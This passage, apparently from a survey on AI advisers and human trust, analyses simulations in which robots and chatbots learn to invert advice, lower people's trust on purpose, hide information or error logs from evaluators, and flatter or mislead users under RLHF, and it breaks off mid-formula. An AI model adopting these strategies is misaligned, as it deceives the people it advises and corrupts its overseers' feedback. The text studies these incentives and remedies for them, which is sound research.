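Real people may fall between the two models. If a person who rejects the advice defies it with probability $q$ and otherwise uses their own judgement, frank advice gains $[t-q(1-t)]\Delta$, and the robot gains by inverting it only when trust is below $q/(1+q)$. With $q=1$ the threshold is 0.5, as before. If one rejection in five is defiance, it drops to about 0.17. Even a little defiance therefore gives the robot an incentive to mislead, but only towards people who hardly trust it.

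### Why the robot lowers trust on purpose

Over a whole mission, the reverse psychology model adds an incentive to change the person's trust. By choosing between frank and inverted advice, the robot can get the person to take the better action with probability $t$ or $1-t$, whichever is larger, so a trust of 0.2 is as useful as a trust of 0.8. The robot should avoid neutral trust, where the person takes the better action only about half the time whatever it recommends. When Guo and colleagues computed the value of each state, they found almost the same value for low trust as for the matching level of high trust.

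From a neutral trust of 0.5, a success raises trust to 0.545, where frank advice leads to the better action 54.5 percent of the time. A failure lowers it to 0.417, where inverted advice leads to the better action 58.3 percent of the time. Because a failure moves trust further from neutral than a success does, the optimal policy switched to inverted advice slightly above neutral trust at every site except the last. Just above neutral, the robot gives up a little reward at the current site to be less trusted at the next.

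Inverted advice usually turns out wrong, which lowers trust and makes further inverted advice work better. The person's experience doesn't correct this, because each time they defy the robot and do well, they have another reason to defy it. The robot therefore gains both by misleading the person about which action it judges better and by lowering their trust.

Low initial trust can even help the robot. When it correctly assumed reverse psychology, its average score was −768 with an initial trust of 0.33 and −798 with an initial trust of 0.67.

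### When the robot is wrong about the person

Guo and colleagues then paired each assumption with each kind of simulated person and ran every combination 10,000 times, so the average scores are accurate to within a few points. The results below are for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33 ($\alpha=50$, $\beta=100$). In the last two rows, the reward also includes a bonus for gaining trust.

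| Robot's assumption and reward | Score if the person defies | Score if the person uses own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology, mission reward | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Disuse, mission reward | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Reverse psychology, trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse, trust bonus | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

A robot that wrongly expects defiance from a disuse-type person scores −809 and leaves trust at 0.22. With the correct model, it scores −711 and leaves trust at 0.48. Under the update rule, trust rises from 0.33 to 0.48 if the robot is right three quarters of the time at all 15 sites, and falls to 0.21 if it is right a quarter of the time. The mistaken robot must therefore have given inverted advice at almost every site.

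The simulation didn't include a person who always ignored the robot and relied on the intelligence report, but the cost table implies that this person would lose 49 points at an average site, or 735 over the mission. The robot with the correct model improves on this by 24 points, while the one with the mistaken model leaves the person 74 points worse off than having no robot. Better sensors don't help the mistaken robot. It scored −803 when its scans were no better than the intelligence report and −809 when they were accurate, because a robot that identifies the right answer more often also inverts it more often.

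The opposite mistake, giving frank advice to someone who defies it, loses a similar number of points. It scores −878, which is 110 points less than the manipulative policy. If the robot had to make one assumption for the whole mission and cared only about the score, it should assume reverse psychology only if it thought there was more than about a 47 percent chance that the person was of that type.

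The robot doesn't have to decide in advance whether a person's distrust will lead to disuse or defiance. When trust is 0.3 and the danger level is 0.8 in both the scan and the report, a disuse-type person who is advised to wear the gear will do so 86 percent of the time, and a defiant person 30 percent. A few frank recommendations would usually be enough to distinguish the two types. The simulated robot never makes this comparison, because its belief covers the person's trust but not their type.

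The robot could also avoid manipulating people by saying nothing. If a defiant person without advice judged as the disuse-type person does, they would score about −735, better than the −768 the robot achieves by manipulating them. At an average site, inverted advice to a defiant person does better than silence only if trust is below about 0.17, and frank advice does better only if trust is above 0.83. Part of the incentive to mislead therefore comes from the rule that the robot must recommend something at every site.

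### A bonus for gaining trust

To correct the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever a recommendation led to a gain in trust. The bonus at site $k$ is

$$\lambda(k)=\frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}},$$

which comes to about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. The idea is that the robot should establish trust early and concentrate on the mission later.

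At a site with a threat probability of 0.8 and a trust of 0.3, inverted advice saves 12 points. Frank advice is right 80 percent of the time and inverted advice 20 percent, so the robot earns an extra $0.6\lambda$ in bonus by being frank. That is 18 points at the first site, which outweighs the 12 saved by inverting, but under 4 at the fifth and almost nothing at the fifteenth. Early in the mission the robot has a further reason to be frank, because staying trusted helps it collect bonuses at later sites. In the simulation, the bonus made the robot frank in most states at the earlier sites, but at the last site it still inverted its advice to anyone with a trust below 0.5.

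With an initial trust of 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the score of a robot that correctly assumed reverse psychology, from −798 to −801. With an initial trust of 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833, because the robot gave up a policy that worked on this person and raised trust only from 0.22 to 0.35. For the disuse-type person whom the robot had misjudged, however, the bonus raised the score from −809 to −763. The bonus thus partly protects against a wrong model, although this person would still have done better alone.

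Despite its name, the trust-seeking reward gives the robot a bonus when its recommendation matches the presence or absence of a threat, whether or not anyone's trust has changed. In the Beta model, trust rises exactly when the recommendation is accurate, but with real people one can happen without the other. Rewarding accuracy then has an advantage, because the robot gets no bonus for winning trust through flattery or by hiding its errors.

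But the recommendation most likely to match the outcome can differ from the frank one. In this mission the two nearly coincide, because the gear becomes worthwhile at a threat probability of 47 percent, close to 50. They differ over a wider range in the armour task, where the threshold is 20 percent. If the chance of gunmen is 30 percent, heavy armour saves 2 seconds on average, but recommending light armour will match the outcome 70 percent of the time. A bonus worth more than 5 seconds would lead the robot to recommend light armour even to a person who always follows its advice.

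### Limiting what the bonus can cost

The size and shape of the bonus were a matter of trial. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, acknowledge that it remained unclear how to design one, and propose a version with a guarantee. The designer picks a function $\Phi$ of the trust state, and at each site the robot receives $\gamma\Phi(\text{next state})-\Phi(\text{current state})$ on top of the mission reward. When one adds up these payments over $N$ sites with the usual discounting, everything in the middle cancels and only the ends remain:

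$$\gamma^N\,\Phi(\text{final state})-\Phi(\text{initial state}).$$

The initial state is the same whatever the robot does, so the bonus can influence its policy only through the final state. In the version that Guo and colleagues derive, $\Phi$ is proportional to the success count $\alpha$. The scheme then adds a reward of $\varepsilon/N$ for each correct recommendation, measured in start-of-mission value, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss of mission reward that the designer will accept. The robot can collect at most $\varepsilon$ in total, by being right at every site, so it will never sacrifice more than $\varepsilon$ of mission reward to earn the bonus.

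A success at the last site also earns the same bonus as one at the first, even though in a mission of 15 sites the discount factor has by then cut the mission reward to less than a quarter of its initial weight. In simulations with a defiant person and a danger level of only 0.06 at the first site, a robot with an allowance of zero again switched to inverted advice at neutral trust. An allowance of 30 made the robot frank in more states, and one of 300 made it frank in most.

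Guo and colleagues noticed that, with the large allowance, low-trust states had a higher total value than high-trust states. They suggest that a distrusted robot has more bonus left to earn. The cancelled sum offers another explanation. It subtracts the starting value of $\Phi$ from the robot's total, and that value is higher for a robot with many past successes. No later choice changes the amount subtracted, so the pattern does not mean that the robot would gain by losing trust.

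### When the person cannot check the advice

In both simulations, the person always finds out whether there was a threat, so an inverted recommendation nearly always shows up as an error. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a setting where some errors stay hidden. A robot advises a player in the card game Cheat on whether to challenge an opponent who may be lying about the cards just played. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying, but the player doesn't know that the robot has this information. When trust is low, the simulated player tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises. The robot learned its policy from 8,000 recorded games in which a simulated adviser gave random advice.

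A robot rewarded only for the team's success learned to use reverse psychology, and did so successfully 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was honest. If the opponent is cheating, the robot says "don't challenge", the distrustful player challenges anyway, and the player sees from the cards that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest, the robot says "challenge", the player declines, and the cards stay face down, so the player doesn't see that the advice was wrong.

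Yu and colleagues then added estimated trust to the reward. Detectable reverse psychology fell to 1,338 cases, but undetectable cases rose to 1,547. A version that counted trust only when it was low cut detectable cases to 192 and left 1,468 undetectable ones. Compared with the original reward, this version reduced total manipulation by more than half but more than tripled the undetectable kind. The researchers present this as a good balance between trust and performance. It also illustrates how an objective that includes trust can favour undetectable manipulation when people judge an adviser only by the errors they see. At low trust, this version led the player to the right decision 42 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for random advice.

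### Does disuse remove the incentive?

Guo and colleagues report that the robot does not manipulate people in the disuse model. For a single recommendation with a shared objective, this follows from $t\Delta\ge0$. Over a longer mission, it depends on three conditions: that frank advice also builds trust, that the robot's advice is better than the person's own judgement, and that the robot and the person share an objective.

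Frank advice builds trust in the simulation because the best action to recommend almost always matches the outcome. In the armour task with a 30 percent chance of gunmen, heavy armour is the better choice on average, but light armour usually matches the outcome. For a person of the disuse type with $\alpha=\beta=50$, recommending light armour instead of heavy adds an average of 1 second to the task but raises their expected trust afterwards from 0.455 to 0.507. A planner that looks ahead will recommend light armour if being followed saves enough time at later buildings. This incentive arises without any defiance, because the person judges the robot by results.

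In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot advising a disuse-type person. When both were extremely averse to risk, trust ended up very low even though they agreed completely. The robot recommended protection because it had the better expected outcome, but the person saw one harmless building after another, judged the robot too cautious and trusted it less. That robot accepted the loss of trust. Good advice can therefore reduce trust even in a model without defiance, and this would create the incentive to give worse advice.

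The second condition, that the robot's advice is better than the person's judgement, determines whether the robot benefits from being trusted. Under disuse, one more unit of trust is worth the difference in value between the recommended action and what the person would have done alone. Guo and colleagues tried a reversed case in which the planner treated the intelligence report as the accurate estimate of danger. The robot then did better by leaving the decision to the person, and assigned a higher value to low trust. This makes sense only if the robot cannot base its recommendations on the better estimate, since otherwise it would do at least as well by being followed. An adviser that knows less than its listener can reasonably prefer to be ignored, and can pursue this harmlessly by admitting that it knows less. But a robot that can only recommend "gear" or "no gear" cannot admit this, so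 it can lower trust only by being wrong.

The bottle-dropping robot arm that Chen and colleagues studied has the same incentive, although people who distrust it only take over the task and never defy it. When distrust leads only to disuse, a robot has no reason to recommend the opposite of what would serve its objective, but it may still have reason to fail on purpose.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) says that its version of the disuse model removes the manipulation problem as long as the robot's values are aligned with the person's, and it drops the trust bonus for that reason. In this model, a person who ignores the robot usually picks the option that is better by their own values. If the robot weighs health and time differently from the person, trust also becomes valuable to it because a person who trusts it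 acts on the robot's priorities instead of their own. The robot then has an incentive to build trust where the two agree and use it where they don't.

A person may keep trusting the robot while this is happening. In the 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues, using an armoured robot for protection takes 10 units of time, and a person who meets a threat without it loses 10 units of health. A scout that weighs the two equally never gains by recommending protection, since a possible loss of 10 is no worse than a certain one. Someone who gives health 70 percent of the weight would want protection whenever the chance of a threat exceeded 43 percent. If threats occur at 30 percent of sites, though, the scout's constant advice to go without protection turns out right 70 percent of the time by this person's own standards, compared with 30 percent of the time if threats occur at 70 percent of sites.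 In the simulations, trust in a robot whose values differed from the person's likewise stayed high when threats were rare and fell when they were common.

### The people in the simulation

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how the person responds, and when the robot's model matched that rule, the robot used it to plan. Running a mission 10,000 times gives a precise average, but it isn't evidence that real people follow the rule. The case for reverse psychology assumes that distrustful people defy advice, and Guo and colleagues cite research on how people influence one another for this assumption.

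The simulated person also reacts to an inverted recommendation exactly as they would to an honest mistake. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trust model is mainly about ability and leaves out benevolence and integrity. Someone who realised that the robot was misleading them on purpose might stop listening altogether, or start to work out what it was trying to get them to do. The planner includes neither response, though either would make the inverted advice useless. It also ignores what happens after site 15. The simulation does not penalise the robot for a final trust of 0.22, but a team that had to work together again the next day would start from that level.

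In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people use a planner of this kind, which assumed reverse psychology and included a fading trust bonus. They counted a recommendation as a success if following it would have brought a higher immediate reward than refusing it, which extends the Beta model to tasks where the right answer depends on a trade-off. With this definition, the model predicted participants' trust ratings with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. They analyzed how trust changed and which personal traits went with it, but did not test whether people who distrusted the drone did the opposite of what it recommended.

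## Planning when the person's state of mind is hidden

The robots in those simulations could calculate a person's trust from the record of right and wrong recommendations. Most advisers have to infer trust from what the person does, and they often can't see the state of the world either. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) gives a general model in which trust and the state of the world are both hidden.

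### Two hidden states, two beliefs

At each step, the system has a state $x$, such as the number of failures in a machine. The person has an internal state $s$, which may include their trust, motivation, self-confidence or reading of the situation. The adviser and the person receive the same observation $y$, such as the quality of the machine's output. The adviser recommends an action $u^{\text{ai}}$, and the person takes an action $u^{\text{h}}$ that depends on the recommendation and on $s$. The adviser sees this action and the resulting shared reward. Dave and colleagues prove that choosing recommendations is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(x,s)$.

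A belief about pairs can be very large. With 100 system states and 100 internal states, it contains 10,000 probabilities. Dave and colleagues prove that the adviser loses nothing by keeping one belief about the system and another about the person, which takes only 200. For any history $h$ of observations, recommendations and actions,

$$P(x,s\mid h)=b^x(x)\,b^s(s).$$

The person and the system affect each other only through things the adviser sees. An unmotivated operator harms the machine only through their actions, so once the adviser has seen an action, it would learn nothing more about the machine from knowing the operator's motivation. A failing machine discourages the operator only through its output, which the adviser also sees. If the two states start out independent, they therefore stay independent given the history.

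The adviser updates its belief about the machine using the action that the person took, not the one it recommended. For the person, the update is

$$b^{s\prime}(s')\propto\sum_s P(s'\mid s,u^{\text{ai}},y')\,P(u^{\text{h}}\mid s,u^{\text{ai}})\,b^s(s).$$

The second factor is the probability that someone in state $s$ would have acted as this person did. The letter's own update rule leaves it out, although its proof of independence includes it. Without this factor, a refusal would tell the adviser nothing about the person. (The preprint also writes a minimum where the adviser should be maximising its reward, an error that the published version corrects.)

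A refusal is harder to interpret when the person's hidden state has several parts. *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues) proposes a robot that suggests moves in the code-breaking game Mastermind and estimates both the player's trust and their skill. A player who rejects a suggestion may distrust the robot or may have found a better move. The robot's reward depends on progress in the game and the effort of evaluating its explanations, but not on trust. The researchers had collected preliminary data from 36 people but had not yet tested the planner.

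### Planning with an approximate model of the person

Designers rarely know how a person's internal state works, so Dave and colleagues let the adviser use an approximate human model. The model must compress the history into a summary that it can update at each step, and it must predict the person's next action with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If the model predicts an 80 percent chance that someone will follow a recommendation and the true chance is 70 percent, the error is 0.1.

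An adviser that plans with such a model loses at most

$$4\varepsilon\Big(r_{\max}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\big(\lVert\hat V\rVert_\infty+r_{\max}\big)\Big)$$

compared with one that knows exactly how the person behaves. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, $T$ is the last step, and $\lVert\hat V\rVert_\infty$ is an upper bound on the value that the planner assigns to any state.

The guarantee is loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $T$ is 10 and the discount factor is 0.95. The adviser can then earn at most 8.6 in total, and the bound on its loss is about $297\varepsilon$. If the prediction error $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, the adviser might lose as much as 3, about a third of the total. If the error exceeds 3 percent, the bound is larger than 8.6, the most the adviser could lose.

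The error also has to stay below $\varepsilon$ after every history and for every recommendation, including those the adviser has never tried. A model fitted to people's responses to frank advice may predict those responses well and still be wrong about how people react to misleading advice. A planner that compares all possible recommendations may then choose a misleading one because of that error.

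The summary of the history doesn't have to represent trust or anything else a designer would recognise. Dave and colleagues suggest using a recurrent neural network, which learns its own summary from records of advice and actions. Designers would then have only unlabelled numbers inside the network to help them check whether the planner raises or lowers trust on purpose.

### An operator who skips small repairs

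Dave and colleagues illustrate the framework with a machine that can have zero, one or two failures. The operator can produce, inspect, make a small repair or make a large one. Production earns 2 points with no failures and 0.5 with one, and loses 1 point with two. A motivated operator follows most recommendations 97 percent of the time, but produces when advised to make a small repair. If the adviser recommends a large repair, the operator makes it and then loses motivation for one step, during which they almost always produce, regardless of the recommendation.

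The adviser sees only what the operator does and a sign of the machine's output quality. Its model of the operator uses the current output and whether the operator followed the last two recommendations. The table shows average rewards over 100 simulations.

| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The machine carries out every recommendation | 14.01 | 26.49 |
| Operator, planner with a model of the operator | 8.22 | 14.47 |
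| Operator, planner without one | 2.76 | 0.73 |

The planner without a model earned less over 20 steps than over 10, so it lost about 2 points in the second half of the longer run. Dave and colleagues don't report the planners' recommendations, but the rules show where these must differ.

Suppose the machine has one failure and the adviser has this information. Either repair will restore the machine 90 percent of the time. The large repair loses 2 points and the small one loses none, so a planner designed for an obedient operator recommends the small repair. The operator ignores the recommendation and keeps producing, which carries a 19 percent chance of a second failure at each step. If the planner also treats the repair as done, it will estimate that the machine is probably fine while the machine's condition gets worse.

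A planner with an accurate model predicts that the small repair won't happen, so it chooses between a large repair and letting the machine run. Working backwards from the last step shows that, if the operator follows all other advice, the large repair is slightly better when at least four steps remain and worse when fewer do. With two failures, the large repair loses only 1 point and is the better choice until the last step. The loss of motivation afterwards does little harm if the repair has worked, since the operator should be producing then anyway. If the repair has failed, the adviser has to wait a step before the operator will try again.

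When the adviser recommends the large repair, it wants the operator to make that repair. But the same rules also reward misleading advice. When the machine works, the adviser wants the operator to produce. A motivated operator produces 97 percent of the time if the adviser recommends production, and always produces if it recommends a small repair. The adviser therefore does best by recommending a repair that the working machine doesn't need. The gain is less than a tenth of a point per step, but it is the incentive behind reverse psychology, and it appears even though the model wasn't designed to study defiance.

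In a second version of the example, Dave and colleagues subtracted about 10 points for small repairs to discourage the adviser from recommending them. But the reward in their model depends on what the operator does, and this operator almost never makes a small repair when advised to. The penalty therefore discourages the recommendation only for a planner that expects the operator to obey. Modelling the operator helped only when the operator's habits lowered the score. In a third version, where producing with two failures carried no penalty, the two planners did about equally well, with 38.07 and 38.01 points over 20 steps.

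In the published version of the letter, Dave and colleagues use an example in which the internal state includes trust, defined as the probability that the operator follows the advice. Otherwise, the operator rests. Advice to do major work lowers trust by 0.05 and advice to do minor work lowers it by 0.02, while advice to rest raises it by 0.3. Trust also falls when the machine runs badly. A planner that learned a model of the operator earned 24 to 50 percent more than one that ignored the operator, even though it looked only five steps ahead.

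If trust is 0.2, an operator advised to do major work will still rest four times out of five, and trust will fall to 0.15. If the adviser recommends rest instead, trust will rise to 0.5. The adviser gains by recommending what the operator would probably have done anyway, because the operator will then be more likely to follow its later advice. This gives the adviser an incentive to manipulate the operator, although a tired operator may have no reason to object.

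### When the person knows something the adviser doesn't

Keeping separate beliefs works only if the person sees nothing that the adviser misses. Dave and colleagues think this holds in most applications, since an AI platform can collect and process large amounts of data. But the person may still know something the adviser doesn't. For example, an operator may hear a grinding noise, or a driver may know that a street is closed for a wedding.

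Suppose the adviser puts the chance that a machine is broken at 20 percent and recommends production. An operator who can hear the machine refuses 90 percent of the time if it is broken and 10 percent of the time if it works. After a refusal, the chance that the machine is broken is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69.$$

An adviser that assumes the operator has no private knowledge leaves its estimate at 20 percent and attributes the refusal to low trust or motivation. It may then look for a recommendation that will get the operator to produce, even though the operator was right to stop. The assumption rules out the best reason for ignoring advice, which is that the operator has information the adviser lacks.

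*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters. In the game, an assistant can act, ask a person for approval, or do nothing, and both receive the same payoff. The paper proves that the assistant has an optimal policy of never asking if the person's observations add nothing to its own, and an optimal policy of always asking if its observations add nothing to the person's.

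When the person and the assistant each know something the other doesn't, the best policy may be a mixture. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system they have. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
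|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

An assistant that never asks earns at most 0.5 on average. One that always asks, without saying which code it has, earns 1, because the person approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. If the assistant can communicate only by asking, its best policy is to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code, which earns 1.75. If it can also tell the person which code it has, the person can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2.

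An adviser can likewise choose between making a recommendation and reporting what it knows. Here "this is modern code" is more useful than "run it" or "don't run it", because the person can combine it with what they already know. A planner that can only make recommendations cannot give this kind of advice.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

People usually know more than an adviser about what they want. In the partially observable assistance games that Emmons and colleagues study, only the person knows the preferences behind the shared reward, and the person and the assistant may see different parts of the world. If the person follows a fixed rule, the assistant again faces an ordinary POMDP, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) calls an assistance POMDP. Emmons and colleagues also consider people who instead choose their best response to the assistant.

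Interference, as before, means giving the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would. One signal gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, for example by deleting entries or adding noise.

One incentive to interfere comes from the assistant's private information. Suppose a person wants to install some software and asks the assistant for a list of the available versions. There are six, but only two work with the rest of the person's system, and only the assistant knows which two. A person who chooses at random from the full list succeeds one time in three. If the assistant can communicate only by removing entries from the list, its best policy is to hide the four versions that won't work, so that the person always succeeds.

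Someone who takes the short list at face value will believe that the other four versions are unavailable, but someone who knows the assistant's policy will learn from it which versions work. The filtered list therefore tells the second person more than the full list would. Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference by single actions from interference by a whole policy. They prove that the best result in some games requires interference by single actions, but that no game requires interference by a whole policy if both players play optimally.

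This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if its messages to the person can contain everything it knows. In the example, it could show all six versions and mark the two that work. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them.

The need to learn a person's preferences also gives an assistant an incentive to mislead them. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a person chooses between two computers from different makers, both with fast ordinary processors. The person cares only a little about the maker and a lot about whether a computer is built for ordinary or graphics processing, and the assistant will later have to choose between those two types for them. Although neither computer is built for graphics, the assistant can learn which type the person prefers by making one look like a graphics machine and seeing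 which one they pick.

The assistant could learn the same thing without the disguise if the person used their choice as a code, picking the first computer if they prefer graphics machines and the second if they don't. This is optimal play, but the two must agree on the code, and the person must be willing to give up the computer they like better. What the assistant learns from a choice depends on the policy it believes the person is following, so it could read the same choice as a preference for that computer's maker or for graphics machines. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also emphasises this feature of assistance games.

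*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for reaching a nearly optimal pair of policies, but both the assistant and the person have to follow a learning algorithm. Letting the person state their preferences is much simpler. Emmons and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive if messages are unlimited in both directions, even when the person takes observations at face value and picks what they like. One-way messages from the assistant to the person aren't enough. Asking won't work when the other side has reason to keep its goals secret. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses hide and seek to study robots that act to make people reveal their goals.

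The remaining incentive is the one in the earlier armour example, where a person chose better after hearing only an average. Messages don't remove it, because it can arise when neither side has private information, and its strength depends on how error-prone the person is. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a person chooses between two settings. The worse one is always worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the person values the better setting at its average, 4. The person again follows the Boltzmann model, now with a parameter $\beta$ that is higher for people who make fewer mistakes. They pick the better setting with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta m})$ when its apparent advantage is $m$.

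At $\beta=1$, the summary gives an average of 3.93 and the manual 3.86, so the assistant should hide the details. At $\beta=0.5$, where the person makes more mistakes, the manual is better, averaging 3.71 to the summary's 3.52. Such a person often errs even when the apparent advantage is 4, and seeing the full advantage of 7 helps them more than seeing the small advantage of 1 hurts. As $\beta$ grows without limit, both averages approach 4 and the incentive to hide the details disappears. Someone who makes more mistakes doesn't necessarily benefit more from being told less, and an assistant that is wrong about $\beta$ may hide information that would have helped.

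Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a shopper. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes. The shopper saw one attribute of each product, and the assistant saw the other attribute for some of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the shopper didn't, each additional hidden product made the result worse. The best number to hide rose as the assistant knew more. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left the shopper no choice. With a more careful shopper, hiding too many products made less use of what the shopper knew.

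### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

The assistants in these games interfere for the person's benefit. Many real systems instead learn from people's ratings, which they can raise by making bad work look good. Two software installation examples show the difference.

In Emmons and colleagues' version, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that needs the program, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Logging is off by default, and without a log the person should not run the experiment, because it would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant switches logging on, the person can check the log and run the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5. An assistant that shares the person's reward therefore switches logging on, even though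 the log reveals its own failures.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and training favours the behaviour they prefer. This assistant can hide error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. Suppose a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −3, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to fix, and not trying 0. If half the attempts succeed, the honest policy is worth 1.5 on average and the policy that hides errors 0.5.

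An evaluator who sees a log with no mention of the program doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If they put the probability of a hidden failure at $p$, they value such a log at $-5p$. The policy that hides errors then appears to be worth $3-2.5p$. This is more than 1.5 whenever $p$ is below 0.6, and in that case training will favour hiding the errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which each state of the world always produces the same observation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its value as it appears to the evaluator. The difference is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates outcomes, minus the average amount by which they underestimate them:

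$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose RLHF finds a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better. The left side must then be larger for this policy, so either $E^+$ is larger or $E^-$ is smaller. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better partly by increasing the evaluator's overestimates. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to reduce the evaluator's underestimates. For example, an assistant may fill the log with details that nobody wants, because a sceptical evaluator would otherwise assume that it had done nothing.

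The trained assistant needs no explicit model of the evaluator. Training selects whatever the evaluator rates highly, so it can produce a policy suited to their mistaken beliefs without anyone writing those beliefs down. In the theory, this result holds even for a careful evaluator, as long as they misjudge what they can't see. It would not hold for an evaluator who knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly, since they would correctly estimate the policy's average value. Lang and colleagues regard such an evaluator as unrealistic.

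One possible remedy is to model what evaluators believe and interpret their feedback accordingly. If an evaluator praises a silent log because they think the assistant never tried, training should treat the praise as approval of not trying, rather than of hiding errors. In four small tests, this correction found the best policy three times and standard RLHF never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. The correction can fail even with a perfect model of the evaluator. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the feedback cannot show how much the evaluator would mind the arrangement.

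*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach less demanding by modeling people's beliefs about a limited set of features, instead of assuming that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of events. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, evaluators watching a video thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the designers had known about this mistake, they could have treated the evaluators' praise as a reward for grasping. Lang and Forré prove that feedback identifies what a person values if the person's beliefs about the observations cover enough combinations of features. They suggest using large AI models to represent those beliefs, but have not yet tested this in practice.

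Experiments with language models have produced the behaviour the theory predicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user ratings. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, and behaved well with everyone else. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, rewarded small models only for their final answers in a search task, and the models' use of a forbidden source rose from under 1 percent of cases to over 99 percent.

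Ratings are also a weak measure of an adviser because people often give them before they know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help simulated customers choose between products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. As the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but average utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did.

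Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its outcome, which the evaluator saw before giving a rating. The chatbot can raise a customer's hopes, but it can't change whether the television has an 8K screen, so false claims no longer earn better ratings once the evaluator sees the outcome. Utility rose during training instead of falling. Satisfaction was still somewhat higher than utility when the evaluator saw only part of the outcome, but the two aligned when the evaluator saw all of it.

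## Reliance that grows with the adviser's own messages

Training on ratings can teach a chatbot to make its advice look better than it is. If people also give higher ratings to an adviser they already depend on, the chatbot can also raise its score by making them more dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser with this option. The paper examines boxing, an old AI safety proposal to make a powerful system safe by letting it only answer questions, since people can always ignore an answer. Oberman accepts this reasoning for any single answer, but studies what happens over a long relationship as people get used to following the advice.

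### Answering or cultivating

In the model, a person follows the advice in each round with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance and the compliance rate are therefore the same number, and each message $m$ changes it:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of reliance that fades each round, and $\eta(m)$ measures how strongly a message builds dependence. Because of the factor $1-\varepsilon$, a message has less effect on someone who already relies heavily on the adviser. With $\eta=0.01$ and no fading, one message raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, or from 0.5 to 0.505.

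The simulated scout could raise trust only by being right, whereas in Oberman's model reliance depends on the kind of message sent, regardless of whether the advice was good. This assumption is a deliberate worst case, but not an absurd one, because conversational systems can express confidence and warmth whether or not they have shown any competence (*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, 2026).

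The adviser has two options each round. It can answer as helpfully as possible, which leaves reliance to fade, or it can cultivate reliance with a message that is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. The cultivating message earns $c$ less approval. Approval also rises with reliance, because, Oberman assumes, a person who already defers to the adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher. The adviser's reward is

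$$r=q(m)+\alpha\,\varepsilon,$$

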